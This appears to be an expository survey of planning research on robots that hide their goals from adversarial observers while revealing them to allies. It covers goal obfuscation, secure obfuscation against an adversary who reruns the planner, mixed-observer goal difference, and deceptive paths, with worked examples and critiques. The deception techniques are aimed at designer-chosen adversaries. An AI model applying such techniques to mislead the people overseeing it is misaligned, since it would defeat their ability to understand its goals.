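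Her belief B is the set of all states the robot could be in. After an observation o, it becomes

B′ = {s′ : some action a leads from a state in B to s′, and O(a, s′) = o}.

A candidate goal is still open if at least one state in the observer's final belief satisfies it. K-ambiguous and j-legible plans both reach the true goal, but a k-ambiguous plan leaves at least k candidate goals open, while a j-legible plan leaves at most j open.

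In one of the paper's examples, four blocks form a tower, which from top to bottom is B, C, A and D. The robot has to put A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. In the shortest plan, which has six steps, the robot puts B and C on the table and then moves A onto B. An observer who knows the starting tower but perceives only the type of each step can work out that the last step put A on B, C or D, so the true goal, A on B, is the only candidate left.

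The program's 3-ambiguous plan has twelve steps. After reaching its goal, the robot lifts C and puts it down, does the same with D, then lifts C again and puts it on D. As far as the observer can tell, the last step may have put B on C or D on C, so all three goals remain possible. Four of the extra steps are unnecessary, because lifting C once and putting it on D would have had the same effect. The search looks for any plan that keeps enough goals possible, not necessarily the shortest.

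Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the observer's beliefs, because ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 states but 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states that she might consider possible.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on 35 problems with k = 5 and j = 3. Each problem had five candidate goals, so the obfuscated plans had to be consistent with all five.

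| Domain | Observations, obfuscated plan | Observations, legible plan | Seconds, obfuscated plan | Seconds, legible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking | 9.3 | 6.9 | 32 | 204 |
| Storage | 7.8 | 5.3 | 38 | 14 |
| Gripper | 6.9 | 6.8 | 56 | 383 |

Hiding the goal made plans longer in the first two domains, partly because the robot wasted time on purpose. Legible plans took longer to compute in two of the three domains, and four problems had no legible plan.

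A Fetch robot also carried out both kinds of plan while adding sugar to a cup as a person watched. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked her to stir, which was meant to distract her, and then used an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asked her to pass the labelled sugar. In the planning model, the request to stir always distracts her, which is optimistic.

### An adversary who reruns the planner

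The basic method hides the goal only if the adversary has no access to the planning process. If she has a copy of the program, she can run it with each candidate goal as the true one and see which run produces the observations she received.

The 2018 paper suggests adding random noise to the search. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more careful version, which they call secure goal obfuscation:

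1. Choose k goals at random, including the true one.
2. Pick one of these k goals at random as a stand-in, and run the planner as if it were the true goal.
3. For each of the k goals, keep a plan that would produce the same observations.
4. Carry out the plan that reaches the true goal.

The adversary can still rerun the program, but she will find only the stand-in, which is the true goal with probability 1/k. According to the book, this works even if she has unlimited computing power and knows about the random choices, provided the goals are independent.

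The goals also have to be equally likely beforehand. If there are two candidates and the observer already gives one a probability of 0.8, observations that fit both equally well leave that probability at 0.8, although k = 2 is supposed to limit it to 0.5.

Repeating a mission can weaken the protection too. Suppose there are six candidate goals, and on each mission the robot leaves three possible, the true goal and two decoys chosen afresh at random. Each decoy has a two-in-five chance of being chosen for a given mission, so after two missions an average of only 0.8 decoys will have appeared both times. A robot that keeps returning to the same goal should therefore keep the same decoys.

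### The mixed-observer problem

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes how a robot can plan when an ally and an adversary are watching it at the same time. Each observer has a sensor model and an initial belief, which it updates by the rule given above. The robot knows both sensor models, so it can predict both beliefs.

Let G_X be the set of goals still open to the adversary at the end, and G_C the set still open to the ally. The quality of a plan is its goal difference,

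GD = (|G_X| − |G_C|) / (n − 1).

The score is 1 when the ally knows the goal and the adversary can't rule out any candidate, 0 when both have the same number of possible goals left, and negative when the adversary has fewer left than the ally.

In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, which makes six possible pairs. The ally's barcode database shows which factory each package came from, but not which of that factory's packages it is. The adversary can't tell any of the packages apart.

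| Packages loaded | Pairs open to the ally | Pairs open to the adversary | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| both from factory A | 1 | 6 | (6 − 1)/5 = 1 |
| one from each factory | 4 | 6 | (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 |

The truck can choose between these loads only if any two packages will do. If a customer has ordered one particular package from each factory, no plan can score above 0.4. The ally would observe the same thing if the two packages from the same factory were swapped, so he can never narrow the possibilities to fewer than four pairs.

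The same score can also describe different situations. A goal difference of 0.4 could mean that the adversary has six pairs open and the ally has four, or that the adversary has three and the ally has one. In the first case the ally still has to guess, and in the second the adversary has a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The score also counts only the goals open at the end, so it doesn't show whether an ally who needs time to prepare learns the goal early enough to help.

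### An optimal method and a faster one

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two ways to find a plan. The first is an integer program, which describes the problem with variables that are either 0 or 1 so that a standard solver can solve it. The variables record which action the robot takes at each step, which state it reaches, what each observer perceives, which states each observer considers possible, and which goals are open at the end. The solver finds the plan with the highest goal difference, |G_X| − |G_C|, for a fixed number of steps. The designer can also require at least k open goals for the adversary and at most j for the ally.

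The printed constraints need one more, which sets a goal's variable to 0 when no state in the observer's final belief satisfies the goal. As printed, they set the variable to 1 if the goal is open but don't set it to 0 if the observer has ruled it out. Since the solver pushes the adversary's count up, it could count goals that the adversary has already eliminated.

The program has to list every state, so it grows quickly. On an 8 × 8 grid with four possible moves and twelve steps, it needs 2 × 64 × 4 × 12 = 6,144 variables just to track possible moves in the two observers' beliefs.

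The second method is a heuristic search. The designer sets k and j in advance, and the search stops at the first plan it finds that reaches the true goal and meets both limits. It gives priority to plans that seem close to three results:

- The robot reaches its true goal.
- The adversary considers k − 1 decoys possible.
- The ally can rule out n − j goals.

To save time, the algorithm first compares small samples of each observer's belief and enlarges them only if it finds no plan. It will eventually find a plan if one exists, but that plan may not have the highest goal difference.

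### What the limits guarantee

If a plan meets the limits k and j, Kulkarni and colleagues guarantee that:

- the adversary can infer the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k
- the ally can infer it with a probability of at least 1/j
- the goal difference is at least (k − j)/(n − 1)

The third guarantee follows directly from the counts. The first two assume that the observers reason perfectly and that all the goals are equally likely. The book adds that the goals must be independent.

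They also depend on the observations fitting every open goal equally well. An observer who expects efficient behaviour, like the simulated one in the tests by Persiani and Hellström, will instead favour the goals that the observed behaviour reaches more efficiently. Suppose the adversary has two goals open, and the behaviour she has seen is the shortest way to one but wastes two steps on the way to the other. If she considers behaviour e times less likely for each wasted step, she gives the first goal a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If that is the true goal, this is well above the promised limit of 0.5.

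Kulkarni and colleagues argue that their plans would confuse programs that recognise goals this way, because the robot doesn't always act efficiently and every open goal has a valid plan that fits the observations. This is a good defence against an adversary who wrongly expects efficiency, but a weaker one against an adversary who has a copy of the planner, because the published mixed-observer search leaves out the secure version's random choices.

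The guarantee for the ally requires him to keep track of every state that fits what he has perceived, which a program can do but a person probably can't. The 2019 tests simulated both observers, so they don't show whether a human ally would recognise the goal.

### Tests on six domains

The experiments used thirty generated problems in each of six domains, including Gridworld. In Gridworld, the adversary perceives only whether a move is vertical or horizontal, while the ally perceives only whether it is "north or east" or "south or west". If both know where the robot started, the ally can always work out which diagonal it is on, because each north or east move takes it one diagonal up and each south or west move takes it one diagonal down. The adversary can't do this, so after a few moves back and forth she has to consider cells in several directions, while the ally can still tell apart goals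 on different diagonals.

The integer program ran on three small domains (Gridworld, box-pushing and a recycling robot), with three candidate goals per problem, and had the highest average goal difference in every domain. The heuristic search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers was fastest but had the lowest goal difference. The three methods differed significantly as a group in a statistical test, but this alone doesn't show that each one differs from the others.

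The integer program did not run on the three larger domains, which had five candidate goals per problem. The researchers therefore used only the heuristic search there, with k = j = 3.

| Domain | Mean goal difference | Standard deviation | Extra goals open to the adversary, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Logistics | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Driverlog | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

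The last column is the goal difference multiplied by n − 1 = 4. On average, the adversary finished with only about one more open goal than the ally, even though the ally had better sensors. Both perceived the type of each action, but the ally also learned something about the objects, for example that the robot had stacked either block a or block b. With k = j = 3, the method guarantees only that the difference isn't negative, so the ally and the adversary could both end up with a one in three chance of guessing the goal.

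The mixed-observer search still did better than two older planners, one that only hides the goal and one that only reveals it. The older planners had lower average goal differences, and some of their plans left the adversary with fewer open goals than the ally. This was to be expected because the researchers effectively placed no limit on what the other observer could learn. Of the 90 problems in this comparison, 7 timed out after 20 minutes (3 in Logistics and 4 in Driverlog).

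### Unknown or similar sensors

The method depends on the robot knowing what each observer can perceive. Suppose the truck may deliver any two packages and loads both from factory A. If the adversary has secretly obtained the barcode database, she identifies the pair immediately, and the goal difference falls from 1 to 0.

A designer who is unsure about this could average over the possible sensors. If the adversary has the database with a probability of 0.1, her chance of identifying two packages from factory A is

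0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25.

With one package from each factory, the adversary's chance is 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.175, but the ally's chance falls from 1 to 0.25. Loading both packages from factory A looks better unless a leak would be very harmful. The 2019 method uses one known sensor model for each observer, so the designer would have to extend it to make this comparison.

Kulkarni and colleagues also say that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensor model. This is true if the observers also start with the same beliefs, because they will always consider the same goals possible, and every plan will have a goal difference of 0. But the problem allows different initial beliefs, which could be enough to produce a difference. In the cooking demonstration, two people with the same view would both see the robot lift the unlabelled container, but only one who already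 knew what was in it would know that the robot was adding sugar. The robot and its ally could also agree on signals beforehand.

When the ally and the adversary have similar sensors, the robot may have to leave its ally partly uncertain about the goal. Suppose there are six candidate goals, and one plan narrows them to one for the ally and two for the adversary, for a goal difference of 0.2. Another plan narrows them to two for the ally but leaves the adversary with all six, for a goal difference of 0.8. The second plan scores higher, but it is a poor choice if the ally has to bring the right equipment. Setting j = 1 would exclude it. The designer therefore needs to know how much the ally has to understand, which the goal difference doesn't measure.

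### Observers who weigh probabilities

The 2019 method treats each goal as either possible or ruled out. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) instead model each observer as assigning a probability to every goal, and they plan a path across an open plane. Each observer sees only part of the plane and has a motive rated from −1 (a determined adversary) to +1 (a full ally).

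The observers expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less probable as the path looks more like a detour from the direct route to it. If the path so far has an extra cost of 1 for one goal and 2 for another, and the two were equally likely at first, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. A path's legibility to an observer is the average probability of the true goal over the part that she sees, with earlier moments counting more. The robot tries to maximise

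Σ M × legibility for the allies + Σ |M| × (1 − legibility) for the adversaries,

where M is an observer's motive.

The program DUBIOUS starts with a straight path, tries random variations and gradually improves the path. The designer chooses whether the robot heads for a decoy goal while an adversary is watching or stays out of the adversary's sight. The table gives the legibility scores for three scenes. A low score is good when the observer is an adversary.

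| Scene | Path | Ally's score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views overlap in part | straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | avoid the adversary | 0.540 | 0 |
| Ally (+1) sees part of what the adversary (−0.25) sees | straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Adversary (−1) sees part of what the ally (+0.25) sees | straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
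| | decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

In the first scene, the robot can pass through the ally's view and go around the adversary's, so it does better with both observers. In the other two scenes, one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, and misleading the adversary lowers the ally's score about as much as the adversary's.

In the second scene, the planned path scores 0.390 + 0.25 × 0.600 = 0.54 even by the problem's own formula, which is lower than the straight line's 0.431 + 0.25 × 0.558 ≈ 0.57. DUBIOUS rewards the adversary's belief in the decoy instead of her doubt about the true goal, which may explain the lower score.

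The score of 0 for avoiding the adversary also overstates how well the robot hides its goal. An observer who sees nothing can still guess, and with n equally likely goals she has a 1/n chance of being right. She may do better if the robot's absence gives her a clue. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that the robot knows each observer's view and motive, that neither changes, and that the observers don't talk to each other. The scenes have no obstacles, and the observers are simulated.

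*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also moves away from counting goals. It uses information theory to measure how well the robot hides something from a single eavesdropper. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, can differ even when the number of possible goals is the same. Six equally likely goals have an entropy of 2.58 bits. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, the entropy is only about 0.70 bits, although all six are still possible.

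Hiding a goal is harder when the adversary suspects deception. Lepers and colleagues point out that their model of the observer's belief assumes she doesn't know the robot may be trying to deceive her. If she did know, she would interpret each move in light of the robot's reasons for misleading her, so the designer would typically need game theory. They also note that a robot rewarded only for hiding its goal may do nothing.

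An adversary may also be able to interfere with the robot's surroundings. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) criticises earlier work on deceptive paths for assuming that the observer can't do this, and extends the problem to adversaries who can. For example, if the truck's opponent can close a road, the truck needs to keep her uncertain about its goal until it has passed that road. Leaving her uncertain at the end doesn't help if she guessed the goal earlier.
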